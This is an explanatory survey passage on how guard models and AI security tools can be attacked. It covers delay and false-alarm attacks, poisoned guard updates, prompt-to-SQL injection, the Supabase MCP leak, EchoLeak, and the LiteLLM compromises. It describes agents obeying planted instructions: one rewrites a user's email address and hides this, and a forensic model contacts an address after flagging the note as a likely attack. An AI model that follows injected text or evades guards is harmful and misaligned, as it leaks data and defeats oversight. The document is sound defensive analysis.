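A program could also limit how much a reasoning guard writes and, when the guard reaches the limit, pass the text it was checking to a classifier guard instead of automatically allowing or blocking it. An attacker would then have to both delay the reasoning guard and deceive the classifier. The classifier has to judge the whole text again, not just look for signs of a delay attack, because Protect AI's detector gave the delaying texts an injection probability below 0.001.

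Zhou and colleagues' results don't clearly support their argument that more capable guard models are more vulnerable to this attack because they follow the planted text more faithfully. A text made for the web agent's guard multiplied checking time by 27.6 on GPT-4o-mini, but by 6.9 on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and by 2.8 on Qwen3.5-9B. Models that already write a lot may have less room to slow down.

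Separate queues limit how far a delay can spread. The vendor could give each client its own share of the guard's capacity, and the shop could queue checks on reviews and emails separately. In the example with four places, reserving one for emails would let deliveries go out while the hostile review held up the other three, but customers asking about the oak table would still have to wait. The shop would also pay for a reserved place that was idle for much of the day.

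The shop can avoid most of the delay from checking reviews by storing the guard's verdicts. The guard checks each review once, when someone posts it, and the assistant receives only reviews that have passed. A review that takes 12 minutes to check then delays only its own publication. The program should store each verdict with the exact text of the review, so that an edited review needs a new check.

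Stored verdicts don't help with material that arrives during the task, such as an incoming email, or with proposed actions, which depend on what the customer has asked. They also go out of date when the vendor updates the guard, so the shop has to recheck its whole collection. An attacker could flood the posting queue with new reviews, but the shop can limit how many each account submits. Zhou and colleagues did not test stored verdicts or separate queues, so the case for both is based on how such systems work, not on measurements.

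To delay the shop's assistant in practice, an attacker would need the shop to use a reasoning guard that reads reviews during the conversation and has a generous limit on what it writes. The attacker would also need an open guard similar enough to the shop's to practise on. Producing the texts is cheap, at $0.07 to $0.46 per new variant in the coding-agent experiment. This attacker needs less information than a thief, because the text doesn't have to fit the customer's request and the shop's slow replies show whether it works. Attackers have reportedly already planted text to halt an AI system's analysis.

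### Deliberate false alarms

A guard can also stop a service by wrongly rejecting harmless requests, even if it responds quickly. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for short strings that would make a guard reject any ordinary request they were attached to. When the attacker had full access to Llama Guard 3, a Meta guard that screens for harmful content in general, strings of about 30 characters blocked more than 97% of harmless requests, including general questions, programming tasks and maths problems. The models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

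An attacker who could only query Llama Guard 3 still got it to block about 85% of requests when the attack string was always at the beginning or end, and 51% when its position varied. The attack was much less effective on GPT-4o, where the refusals came from the model's own safety training. GPT-4o refused 12% to 15.5% of requests when the attacker used its responses to search for strings, and 0.7% when the strings came from the search on Llama Guard 3.

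Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to attack. With full access and a varying position, the success rate rose from 53.5% on the first version to 83.5% on the third. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that developers had paid too little attention to false positives. They also tried two existing defences, one of which randomly changes the text before it reaches the guard. The defences reduced the attack's success but left the guards of little use, since the guards then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

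This attacker needs an unusual kind of access, because the string has to be in the template that a user's software wraps around every request. Getting it there means exploiting a flaw in that software or tricking the user into installing a malicious template. Someone who can only post a review does not have that access to the shop's assistant.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on systems that retrieve passages from a large collection before answering a question. The attacker planted one text for each question they wanted to block, and these texts made up roughly 0.1% of the collection or less. GPT-4 then refused 79% of the targeted questions in one dataset and about 25% in each of two others. The attacker knew the questions in advance but could not query the model or see how the system chose passages.

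Suo and colleagues extended the idea of deliberate false alarms but did not repeat the earlier experiment on newer guards. The refusals in their tests came from the models' own safety training, so removing a separate guard would not have prevented them. GPT-4 and the other models they tested are also old. Zhou and colleagues provide some more recent evidence from OpenHands, where they saw false alarms as a side effect of delay. The agent rated none of its actions as high-risk before the attack, but text planted in two kinds of project file led it to give legitimate actions high and medium ratings that would have blocked them.

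An attacker may not need to deceive the guard. A review that contains an obvious injection will set off a correct alarm. If the program then refuses the customer's whole question, one such review under each product can stop the assistant from discussing anything the shop sells. The customer still gets her answer about the table if the program withholds only that review, or deletes the injected passage as PromptArmor does.

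The harm therefore depends a good deal on how much the program blocks after one alarm. Checking each review in a separate call also prevents a planted text from changing the verdict on someone else's review. In practice, the attacker needs a place to post and a program that blocks more than the text that caused the alarm. The shop can test whether its program does this by posting a harmless injection under one product and asking the assistant about that product.

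### Poisoned updates

Blocking less after each alarm does not help if the guard has learned to flag the wrong things. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, showed how attackers could teach it to do so through Rapid Response, a method for updating guards quickly. The guards in question look for jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. According to Huang and colleagues, Anthropic uses the method in its deployed safeguards. An update has three steps:

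1. The operator collects jailbreaks that got past the current guard.
2. A language model writes several variants of each one, so that the guard learns to recognise the method and not just one wording.
3. The operator labels the variants unsafe, adds ordinary conversations labelled safe, and trains the next version of the guard on both.

In the second step, a language model reads text that attackers wrote, which exposes the update process to prompt injection. In the experiments, instructions injected into the collected jailbreaks made the model produce harmless texts that the attacker chose instead of variants. These texts entered the training set labelled "unsafe".

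The attacker in this study can submit jailbreaks but cannot change the safe conversations or the labels. Each submission must also still look like a real jailbreak when the operator tests it, or the operator would not collect it. The training set had N = 6,000 examples, half of them variants of 900 collected jailbreaks, so each jailbreak produced about α = 3.33 examples. To poison a share *p* of the training set, the attacker needs

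r = pN / α

poisoned jailbreaks. For 1% of the training set, that is 0.01 × 6,000 / 3.33, or 18. The attacker therefore has to supply 2% of the collected jailbreaks, because half of the training set is out of reach. The 1% is an upper limit, since the injection sometimes fails.

With this much poison, an updated Llama Guard 4 flagged 100% of harmless multiple-choice questions when the attacker had targeted that format, compared with almost none after a clean update. A guard poisoned against professional law flagged 98% of harmless questions on that subject. Across five targeted subjects, the guards flagged an average of 77.8% of harmless questions, compared with 4.7% of questions on other subjects. When the attacker targeted the product name ChatGPT, the guard flagged at least 95% of harmless questions that mentioned it.

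It is less clear how well the attack works on general traffic. The paper's text gives a false-positive rate of up to 88% with 1% of the training set poisoned, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned. Narrow attacks are harder to notice, and some attackers would prefer them. For example, a manufacturer might want the shop's guard to withhold every review that mentions a competing brand.

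Poisoning can also make a guard miss attacks. Huang and colleagues trained guards to treat an unrelated topic as a sign of safety, and one of them then missed up to 96% of harmful requests that mentioned that topic. They did this by adding only examples labelled unsafe to the training data, so a vendor cannot assume that such examples will only make its guard too strict.

### Repairing the update process

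The strongest attacks that cause false positives depend on injected instructions. When Huang and colleagues added a product name to the jailbreaks without injecting instructions, the updated guard flagged only 6% to 9.5% of harmless questions about the product, so they tested two ways to stop the injection.

The first was a screening model, modelled on PromptArmor, that inspected each jailbreak before the variants were written. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. The miss rate varied with the type of attack and reached 24.1% for one aimed at programming tasks. When the model caught an injection, it was unreliable at removing it, deleting everything in 35% of cases and leaving parts of the injection behind in 56%.

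The operator could instead discard every flagged jailbreak. At a false-positive rate of 3.8%, it would also discard about 34 of 900 clean ones, which seems a small loss. An attacker who still needs 18 poisoned jailbreaks to get through would have to submit about 175 if the screening model misses 10.3% of them, or about 75 if it misses 24.1%. That many similar submissions should be easier to notice, particularly if the operator limits how many it accepts from one source. But these figures assume that the attacker does not adapt to the screening model, and PromptArmor did much worse against attackers who adapted.

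For the second repair, Huang and colleagues had Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, write the variants. This reduced the false-positive rate in the professional law test from 98% to zero. They ran only this one test, with a fixed injection, and expect that a stronger attack could succeed. Either repair exposes another model to attackers' text to protect the model that updates the guard.

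Testing each new version before release would expose a broad attack, because a clean update left false positives near zero. But an average over ordinary conversations can hide a narrow attack. Guards that flagged nearly every question about a particular AI product flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. The shop could run its past reviews through each new version and look for brands or products with a sudden rise in alarms. This would not reveal a topic that makes the guard miss attacks, because nobody at the shop would know which topic to try.

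Some update processes put more obstacles in an attacker's way. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that, since April 2026, the Chinese company Sangfor has updated mainly from live traffic and reported attacks. The system handles a new threat in 16 to 24 hours and needs about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over.

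Before the system trains on a new threat, a person at Sangfor has to confirm it with at least 30 examples as evidence. For a new style of jailbreak, the system derives rules from the examples and applies them to requests from the company's own collection, so it does not copy the attacker's text into the training set. It also creates harmless examples in the same style or on the same topic as the harmful ones, which Ming and colleagues use to keep false positives down. These examples should also make it harder for an attacker to teach the guard that a topic or format is dangerous in itself. A language model still reads the attacker's examples to derive the rules, so an injection could in principle enter at that step.

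Other systems update from sources that anyone can contribute to. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that looks for new jailbreak datasets and research papers at regular intervals, such as weekly. It automatically copies examples from the datasets and summarises the papers for its reference collections. An attacker might poison these collections by publishing a dataset, without contacting the operator or attacking one of its clients.

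Developers can also retrain a detector on its own verdicts, which saves the cost of human labels. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that this did not lead to poisoning, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for regular retraining to keep up. This is reassuring about the detector's own mistakes building up over time, but offers little reassurance about a deliberate attacker, who can change methods suddenly and choose examples that the detector will label wrongly.

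To poison the shop's guard, an attacker would have to get past the current version, because the vendor collects the attacks that the guard missed. The attacker would need enough successful attacks to supply a noticeable share of the new examples, and would have to guess how the vendor turns them into training data. Reviews posted in any client's shop might work if the vendor collects from all its clients. The attacker would not learn whether the poisoning had worked until the vendor released the next version. Poisoning is therefore slower and less certain than delaying the guard, but a successful attempt would affect every client that installs the update and would last after the original reviews were gone.

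## A chatbot with database access: four defences compared

A hostile review cannot delay a database permission by triggering a long analysis, or poison its next update. The tests of guard models described so far mostly left out such permissions, so they don't show how much a guard adds to them. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025) compared a guard with three simpler defences in the same application. Its experiments date from 2023 and mainly used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Many of the attacks would probably fail against current models, but the comparison is still useful because the simpler defences depend much less on which model writes the queries.

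### From a question to a query

Pedro and colleagues studied chatbots built with LangChain, a framework that connects language models to databases and other software. LangChain answers a question in three steps:

1. It puts the question into a template with a description of the database's tables, and the model writes an SQL query.
2. It runs the query on the database.
3. It adds the results to the same text, and the model writes an answer from them.

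A simple chatbot stops there, while an agent can go back and run more queries.

Prompt-to-SQL injection is prompt injection that makes the model write a harmful database query. An attacker who can talk to the chatbot can attempt it at step 1. Someone who can only store text, such as a review, has to wait until another user's question retrieves it at step 3. By then a simple chatbot has run its only query, so the stored text can change only the answer. An agent, however, may act on the text by writing another query.

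The test site was a job marketplace whose chatbot could read and change everything in the database. In three of the seven attacks, the user simply asked the chatbot to delete a table, change somebody's phone number or list all the users. Two more attacks got past written instructions that forbade changing the database or reading other people's data. In the second of these, the instructions included the signed-in user's ID number, but the model accepted a claim to be somebody else.

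The last two attacks used text stored in a job advertisement. One made the chatbot report that there were no jobs. The other made an agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker take over the account, and then answer the user's original question as if nothing had happened. In 30 attempts at each attack on the agent, the email replacement always worked and the false report of no jobs worked 60% of the time.

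### The four defences

The first defence restricts the chatbot's database role, a named set of permissions such as reading or changing a particular table. The website keeps two connections to the database open, and the chatbot's uses a role that can only read. The database enforces this limit whatever query the model writes. But the permissions apply to whole tables, so a role that can read the table of users can read every user's row.

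Query rewriting limits the rows. Suppose user 5 has signed in, and the model writes a query for everybody's email address. Before running it, the program replaces the name of the table with a query of its own:

```
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
```

The inner query selects user 5's row, so the outer query can find only that user's address. The developer lists the sensitive tables and the condition for each. The number 5 comes from the sign-in, not the conversation, so a user can't change it by claiming to be someone else. One drawback is that an honest question can get a wrong answer. For example, a customer who asks how her order compares with the average would learn only the average of her own orders.

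With preloading, the program fetches the signed-in user's data before the conversation and puts it in the model's instructions, so the model doesn't have to query the database for it. Long records make this slow and expensive, so preloading suits a delivery date better than ten years of orders. It protects other users only if the model cannot also query the same table. The furniture shop could preload the customer's details and remove the assistant's permission to read the customer table. It would then no longer matter that roles cover whole tables.

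The fourth defence is a guard model that reads the results of each query. Its instructions include examples of attacks, and it returns only "true" or "false". If it detects an attack, the program stops before the chatbot receives the results.

### What each defence stopped

Pedro and colleagues tested the defences on an online bookshop with about 212,000 books and two million reviews. For the stored attacks, they planted text in a product review. The last row of the table gives the time each defence added, as an average or a range.

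| Attack | Restricted role | Query rewriting | Preloading | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks to delete a table | Stopped | | | |
| User asks to change a record | Stopped | | | |
| User asks for everyone's data | | Stopped | Stopped | |
| User gets past a written ban on changes | Stopped | | | |
| User gets past a written ban on reading others' data | | Stopped | Stopped | |
| Stored text falsifies the answer | | | | Stopped |
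| Stored text makes the agent change an email address | Stopped | | | Stopped |
| Time added | Negligible | 1.87 ms | 0.7 ms | 0.35–0.51 s |

The guard added 8% to 20% to the time it took to answer a question, roughly 200 times the delay from rewriting. A person using a shop's chatbot would hardly notice an extra half second, but the guard would add about eight seconds for an agent that runs 20 queries.

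The guard could not have stopped a user from deleting a table, because it reads a query's results only after the query has run. But it was the only defence against the false answer. In that attack, the chatbot runs a harmless query and reads text it has permission to read, so rules that restrict queries don't prevent it. The guard responds by abandoning the answer, so an attacker who wanted to stop people from finding jobs would still succeed for as long as the injected text remained in the database.

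The restricted role would also block changes that nobody tested, while the guard's result holds only for these texts. None of the seven attacks exactly matches the theft that threatens the furniture shop, in which a stored review makes the assistant read other customers' records. Rewriting should prevent that theft, because the program adds the same condition whether the customer or a review prompted the query. A review could still make the assistant send the signed-in customer's own address to a stranger, because the customer is allowed to see that row. To prevent this, the shop also needs its limit on email recipients.

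### A more accurate guard

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, tested the guard more thoroughly. They hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, then gave the guard 60 of the analysts' stored attacks. A guard running on GPT-3.5 caught 55% when it saw only the query results, 88% when it also saw the user's question, and all of them when it also had to write a sentence of analysis before its verdict. A guard running on GPT-4 caught 98%, 95% and 93% in the same three arrangements, so adding the question and the analysis helped only the weaker model. Both additions also make a guard somewhat easier to manipulate or delay.

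To make the guard faster, the team put a small classifier in front of it. If the classifier raises an alarm, the program skips the larger model. This cut the total time for the 60 attacks from 147 seconds to 64. Harmless results raise no alarm, however, so the classifier, the larger model and the chatbot all have to read them, and an ordinary customer waits slightly longer than before.

The combined guard caught 99.55% of 1,120 attacks, missing about five, and flagged none of 150 harmless results. A language model had produced many of the attacks by rewording texts that the analysts wrote to fool chatbots, not this guard. This fixed test therefore doesn't show how well the guard would stop attacks designed to evade it. Zero false alarms in 150 is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%, or 200 blocked answers in 10,000.

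The five applications had few protections of their own, and the analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of attack, application and model. Two simple limits ruled out some attacks. One application's code refused any query that would change data. Another ran only one query per question, so stored text could not trigger a second.

### A rule in the program or in the database

The later study left out restricted roles, because someone has to set them up in the database and the team wanted defences that work inside LangChain. It used a query checker instead, a piece of code that lets through only queries that read data. The checker stopped the same four attacks as the restricted role. (Pedro and colleagues now gave 0.7 ms as the time added by the checker, the figure they had earlier given for preloading.)

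The checker is a weaker control than the role it replaced because it has to predict what the database will do with a query, and it can be wrong, much as network monitors were about packets. In PostgreSQL, the database used in the first study, a query that looks like a read can call a function that changes data. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) mentions published vulnerabilities in frameworks of this kind, including some that let users get around a supposedly read-only limit.

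The rewriter has a similar weakness because it too contains a parser. It must find every reference to a sensitive table, including references in nested queries and through views (stored queries that other queries can use like tables). If it misses one, the query could return everyone's rows. Even specialists in database software make mistakes with this kind of code. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P* (2026) describes an error in code that builds queries for Supabase, a database service. The error could let text from a web address run as SQL with high privileges. Anthropic found it by analysing the source code and had not yet reproduced it on a running system.

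Row-level security puts the same rule in the database. An administrator attaches a condition to a table, for example that the customer number in a row must match that of the signed-in customer, and the database applies it to every query from an ordinary role. This has the same effect as the nested query above, but the database applies the condition after working out which tables the query uses, so the defence doesn't depend on a second parser interpreting the query the same way. The shop has to take the customer number from the sign-in and make sure that the model's SQL cannot change it. The rule must also apply to the assistant's database role.

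*Prompt-to-SQL Injections* recommends that developers go further and have the model only fill in values in queries that a programmer has written, instead of writing SQL itself. Developers still need a rule about which rows each user can read. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe a public chatbot that passed order numbers to a fixed lookup, which never checked who was asking. Anyone who supplied another customer's order number could obtain that person's email and delivery addresses.

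Research on text-to-SQL, the translation of questions into database queries, has mostly left permissions to the database. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) observes that such models aim for correct queries and assume that database permissions will filter them later. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tests whether the system itself respects a user's role. It defines the right decision for a user with role *r* as

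allow if Perm(Y*) ⊆ Πᵣ, otherwise deny

where Y* is the query an expert wrote for the question, Perm(Y*) is the set of permissions that query needs, and Πᵣ is the set the role holds. This is a sensible standard for honest questions. Under attack, the model may write a different query, Y, that has nothing to do with the question. A database checks Perm(Y), the permissions needed by the query it is about to run, which is the check that matters to the shop.

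*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) still recommends read-only roles and access rules for each type of user. None of these studies measured how well row-level security withstands injected queries, so the argument for it is based on how databases work.

### What newer models change

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to those in the 2023 study against newer models and found that the simple ones no longer worked reliably. They did not try to improve the techniques, so a more determined attacker might do better.

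Their main experiment, in April 2026, used web requests instead of SQL. A chatbot for concert tickets could fetch web addresses from inside the company's network, and the attacker tried to make it fetch administrative pages that outsiders could not reach. They tried each attack ten times on each of seven models. Without restrictions, the four attacks typed into the chat never succeeded on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, but always succeeded on the older Llama 3.3.

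Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian then added a list of permitted addresses to the model's instructions. The typed attacks now failed on every model, but an attack planted in a concert review succeeded ten times out of ten on Llama 3.3, up from six without the list. On GPT-oss, another open model, it fell from five successes to none. The Llama result shows that a list in the instructions gives no protection if an attack can get the model to ignore it. It doesn't show that the list made the model more vulnerable, because the review used in this test had been changed to claim that the list was different.

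A shop with a recent model is therefore less exposed than the 2023 figures suggest, but its risk can change whenever it switches models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian say the most important protection is checks in the application's own code. For databases, they recommend read-only roles, a list of permitted tables and a check of each query's parsed structure.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase provides PostgreSQL databases and a connector that lets agents query them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a demonstration by the company General Analysis. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains an attacker's instructions. The agent follows them by reading a private table of access tokens and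 copying its contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

Here a single connector supplied access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

The database's row-level security applied to customers but not to the agent, which used the service role, a privileged account exempt from those rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that the connector does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledges that it ran with higher privileges in this case. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* calls the episode a data leak, but Supabase wrote in September 2025 that there had been no reported leak of a customer's data through the connector.

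Of the four defences in the 2023 study, a restricted role would have stopped the attack most reliably. Without permission to read the token table, the agent could not have leaked the tokens. With read-only access, it could have read them but not written them into the ticket. The connector already had a read-only mode, which its documentation recommended. Willison and Supabase still consider a read-only connection risky. An agent that can also send email could leak the tokens that way.

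Query rewriting would probably have failed in its published form, which limits users to their own rows. The user here was a developer allowed to see every row, so filtering by user would have removed nothing. Query rewriting would have helped only if someone had also blocked access to the token table. Preloading would have worked if the program had fetched the tickets itself and not let the agent run queries.

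A guard on query results would have scanned the ticket before the agent processed it and might have detected the instructions. Supabase tried two related measures, wrapping query results in warnings and using models to classify dangerous content. It reports, without figures, that they reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It mainly advises keeping agents away from live customer data and connecting them to test databases or anonymised copies.

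The furniture shop could make the same mistake with its staff. Row-level security may protect customers from one another when they use the website's assistant. But if an employee asks an agent with an administrator's account to summarise the week's reviews, a model that can read every customer's record will also read the hostile review.

### The guard's own privileges

The same reasoning applies to a language model used as a guard. Pedro and colleagues concede that using one means "bringing back the prompt injection problem", but they limited the damage by giving it no access to the database. If an attacker deceives the guard through a review, the restricted role and the rewriter still limit what the chatbot can do. The rewriter also keeps other customers' rows from the protected tables out of the results the guard inspects.

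The shop could instead give its guard a database account, so that the guard can check whether the address on an outgoing email belongs to the customer. The guard serves every customer, so the simplest account would let it read every customer's row. The shop would then have moved that access from the assistant to another model that reads the attacker's text. Instructions hidden in a review could make the guard run the query that the database blocks for the assistant. The shop can avoid this by having ordinary code compare the addresses and give the guard only the result.

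Even a guard with no credentials can create a similar problem if it logs the query results it reads, because the database's roles and row-level rules do not cover the log. The log also keeps the hostile reviews the guard caught. If an employee later asks an agent with administrator access to explain the week's alarms, the agent will read those reviews, much as Cursor's agent read the support ticket. The shop can reduce this risk by logging only each review's number and the guard's verdict, and by giving the agent that reads the log a role without access to customer records.

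## Reports from deployed systems

In March 2026, a deployed product leaked secrets through a guard's log. Cases like this show what goes wrong outside the laboratory. A guard adds attack surface when an attacker can target it or get in through it. In many published cases, however, the guard only failed to stop an attack, and the system would have been just as exposed without it, so these cases are evidence about miss rates rather than added attack surface.

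### Attacks that got past a filter

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An outsider could make the assistant leak that data by sending a single email, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that neither Microsoft's injection classifier nor its restrictions on links and images stopped the attack.

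The research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the company finished its patch in May. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. EchoLeak also shows a weakness of deterministic controls. The restrictions on links and images were rules in ordinary code, and such rules protect only against the formats and destinations that their programmers anticipated. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products.

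Two similar reports followed in August 2026. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, found that a web page could make xAI's assistant Grok send a user's chats and personal information to an attacker. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) attributes this to filters that did not recognise the instructions in the page. xAI had known about the flaw since June, but Grok was still leaking data when the press reported it. Earlier the same week, another attack made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a password despite its safeguards. SC Media mentions no fix for either flaw and no comment from either company, so both cases are less firmly established than EchoLeak.

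### Malware written for an AI analyst

Security companies use language models to help examine suspicious programs. Such a model does much the same job as a guard, and it has to read whatever the malware's author has put in the file. The Indian Express reports that in 2026 the security firm Socket found injected text designed to shut down this kind of analysis. The text also included a request for instructions on building nuclear or biological weapons, which developers train their models to refuse. The attacker presumably hoped that a model that refused the request would abandon the analysis too. Check Point, another security firm, found a similar prototype. The newspaper does not describe any product that either text stopped.

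The damage from a refusal depends on what the surrounding program does next. If it lets the content through, the attack succeeds. But ordinary software has little reason to contain questions about weapons, so the program can reasonably treat a refusal as suspicious and hold the file for a person to check. The furniture shop could likewise withhold any review that its guard refuses to judge.

Defenders have tried the same technique on attackers. Tracebit, a security company, placed text meant to provoke a refusal in a decoy password or key for an intruding AI agent to find. It tested this "context bombing" in a simulated account on Amazon's cloud service, with agents built on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results over 152 runs were as follows.

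| Outcome | Without the planted text | With the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent took over the account as administrator | 57% | 5% |
| Agent compromised the account completely | 36% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 took over the account | 93% | 0% |

If Tracebit divided its runs evenly among the five models and two conditions, each model had about 15 runs in each condition, and the 93% for Opus 4.8 would be 14 of 15. Zero successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%, so the drop is large, but the true rate may not be zero. Tracebit was also testing its own method against attackers who hadn't prepared for it. An attacker who knew about the method could switch to a model that refuses less, or remove suspicious text before the agent reads it.

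The test shows that a short passage can stop a capable model. Opus 4.8, which Tracebit called its most capable agent, fell from the highest success rate Tracebit reported to zero. This is relevant to guards, which may run on the same models, but a guard would not necessarily refuse as often. In the PromptArmor experiments, a model used as a guard recognised many of the instructions it had obeyed as an agent. A guard also only has to label a request for weapons instructions, so it has less reason to refuse than an agent that seems to have received the request.

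Andy Smith, Tracebit's chief executive, told *Wired* that agents keep refusing once the text is in their context, the material the model has read so far. This gives the shop a reason to start each check with an empty context, because if the guard kept a running history, one review containing the text could stop it from giving any later verdicts.

### A proof of concept from forensics

An investigator who examines a seized computer has to read files that the suspect controlled. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) built a proof of concept to see what a suspect could achieve if a language model helped read those files. They planted undisguised notes on copies of a made-up disk, with no real investigation involved. A small open model, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, then examined the contents through the forensic program Autopsy.

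One disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note claiming that they showed triceratops. When the investigator asked for pictures classified as rhinos, the model answered that there were none, although it did mention the note. A different note made the model write a report to the investigator's computer that falsely described disk corruption. A third led it to contact a web address, which in a real case could have warned the suspect that someone was examining the device.

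The model wrote that the note might be an attack, then complied and contacted the address anyway. A guard's written analysis therefore gives no protection if the model can still act against it. The program around a reasoning guard should enforce the guard's verdict and flag for closer review any analysis that raises a suspicion but ends in approval.

Each of the three results comes from a single run. For an attack to succeed, the model had to find the note, which it often failed to do in other trials, and then follow it. Larger models were misled by the notes less often. Autopsy's own connection gave the model read-only access, so the model could write a file or contact a website only through extra tools that the investigator had attached. Breitinger and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Thornton tested eight models that review code. He planted comments saying that the code had passed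 an earlier audit, and these made no significant difference to what the models concluded.

Restricting the tools would have prevented the false report and the web request, but not the wrong answer about the photographs. Autopsy's connection returned every file as text, so the model could read the note but not see the pictures that contradicted it. When Breitinger and colleagues gave it a tool for viewing images, it reported the contradiction. Adding the tool did not help the other model they tried. For the shop, this suggests that giving a guard independent facts may sometimes help more than giving it stricter instructions. If a review claims that the shop has changed its refund address, a guard with access to the address on file can check the claim.

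A false note could also mislead a human examiner, but an examiner would not obey an instruction found in the evidence, so that part of the exposure comes from adding the model. If a supplier sells everyone the same forensic product with the same built-in instructions, suspects can also buy a copy and practise on it. Breitinger and colleagues note that the attacker still has to guess which product and version the investigators use.

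### A security scanner as the way in

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM through a security tool. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that sits between a company's applications and the providers of language models. It forwards requests, can run guards on them, and holds the access keys for the providers' services.

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. The versions searched a user's computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, an open-source security scanner. As LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, they describe three weaknesses that together let the attackers in:

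1. LiteLLM's automated build did not fix which version of Trivy it used, so it picked up a compromised one.
2. All steps of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could see what the other steps needed.
3. That environment held long-lived passwords for publishing new releases, which the compromised scanner could read.

The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI isolated them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the stolen publishing credential to Trivy. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, add that the attackers had first got into Trivy by abusing one of its automated workflows. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected because its build used fixed versions of the packages it needed.

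None of these accounts describes anyone deceiving a language model. Trivy is an ordinary program, and it did harm because it could read passwords it didn't need for scanning code. Another compromised component in the same environment could have stolen them too, so the case doesn't show that security tools are more dangerous than other software. They may be more attractive to attackers, though. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Kiran Raj of the security firm Endor Labs argues that attackers choose such tools because they run where valuable credentials are likely to be.

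Koret and Ormandy had recommended separating inspection from privileges in antivirus software. LiteLLM applied the same principle after the attack by moving its security scans and its release publishing into separate environments. It also began replacing permanent passwords with short-lived ones. If the furniture shop runs a guard on its own servers, it should pin the guard's software to one version and keep the keys to its customer database out of that software's reach.

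### A second compromise seven months later

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM published another malicious release, and the company acknowledges that this time its own release system built and signed it. LiteLLM had begun signing its ready-made images after the March attack so that users could confirm where they came from. In October an attacker controlled the signing process, so a valid signature no longer meant that a release was safe. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the package stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes, and that some of the ready-made images that the March attack had not affected were also malicious.

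The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* quotes LiteLLM's later analysis. In May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform for running agents. The team noticed the exposed keys and marked them for cancellation, but never cancelled that one. On 10 October an attacker used it to reach the platform, which held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's code repositories. The platform needed a token only to propose code changes, but this one gave full control of every repository. The attacker used it to obtain similar tokens from two engineers.

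LiteLLM required one engineer to start each release and another to approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The owner's token led to both, so the two steps were not independent safeguards. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed a rule that approval also required an account tied to a particular device. That rule might have stopped the attack, since a stolen token would not have been enough.

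The published account describes a leaked key and excessive permissions, not a prompt injection. AI was indirectly involved because the company had given the token to its agent platform. Someone who deceived an agent on that platform might have been able to misuse the token. The shop faces a similar risk if it lets a guard look things up with an administrator's account.

On the day of the attack, the company suspected a recently patched vulnerability and believed the attacker had found the tokens in its logs. It has since replaced that account and warned that some of its first statements were inaccurate or incomplete. Even first-hand reports therefore need a date, and those written during an attack deserve the least weight.

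### Failures in the protective code

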